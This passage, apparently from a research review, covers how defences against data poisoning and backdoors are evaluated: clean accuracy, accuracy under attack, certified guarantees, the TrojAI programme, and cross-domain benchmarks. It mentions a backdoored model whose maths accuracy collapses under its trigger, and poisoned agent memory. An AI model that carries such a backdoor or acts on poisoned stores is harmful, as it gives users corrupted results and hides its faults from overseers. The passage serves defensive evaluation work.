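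Measuring accuracy on clean inputs would show whether a defence ruins ordinary performance, but it misses backdoors. One backdoored model in the *Critical-CoT* study solved 89.6% of the maths problems normally but only 4.9% under attack.

Accuracy under attack measures how useful the system remains, but the result depends on which questions the test includes. In Karunanidhi's study of agent memory, the strengthened trust setting did well in one poisoned store but made the memory useless when the answers were in untrusted text. A narrow attack can also go unnoticed in an average, since promoting one film hardly changes overall recommendation quality.

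Certified performance is the level that a proof guarantees against any attack within the budget, so it doesn't depend on the researchers having thought of the right attack. But the guarantee covers only the kind of harm that the theorem specifies. For example, Jia and colleagues' recommender can have high certified precision while a seller's product still gets onto the list. A certificate can also understate a defence's protection. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting still protected their models after every certificate had failed.

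An operator therefore needs several of these measures for the same version of the system. Reporting the lowest attack success at one cut-off and the highest clean accuracy at another would describe a defence that nobody could run. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records attack success alongside performance on the original task before and after poisoning, which is a sensible minimum. To test a defence, the operator should also measure the share of clean records it blocks.

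### Benchmarks that cover several kinds of system

The broadest tests so far come from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams built detectors that check trained models for backdoors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme began with image classifiers in 2020 and later added text models, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and large language models.

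*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a technique that works well for one type of AI often fails for another. Even when the general approach stayed much the same, teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Searching for the trigger itself lost less of its effectiveness as models grew, but took more computation. These results are good evidence about detectors for finished models, but the programme did little work on finding poisoned records in training data.

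Other benchmarks are narrower. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024) provides a common procedure for three types of data and eleven datasets, because most backdoor defences were designed for only one type. *Lie Detector* (2025) compares defences on image classifiers and on models that combine images with text, and had to extend some defences beyond their original setting. It poisons 10% of the data in most tests, so its results are weak evidence about rare poison. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* tests defences against both poisoned data and made-up model updates, under several training methods and degrees of difference between devices, but only in federated learning.

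None of these benchmarks covers both recommenders and language models, so testing whether a defence transfers between them means comparing separate experiments, which usually differ in their attacks, budgets and measures. A direct test could give the attacker 20 of 1,000 accounts in each system, set each defence to block the same share of honest accounts, and compare the share of harm prevented. The accounts would have to supply similar amounts of data in both systems, because 20 accounts that each write 1,000 documents are a much larger attack than 20 that each rate 100 films.
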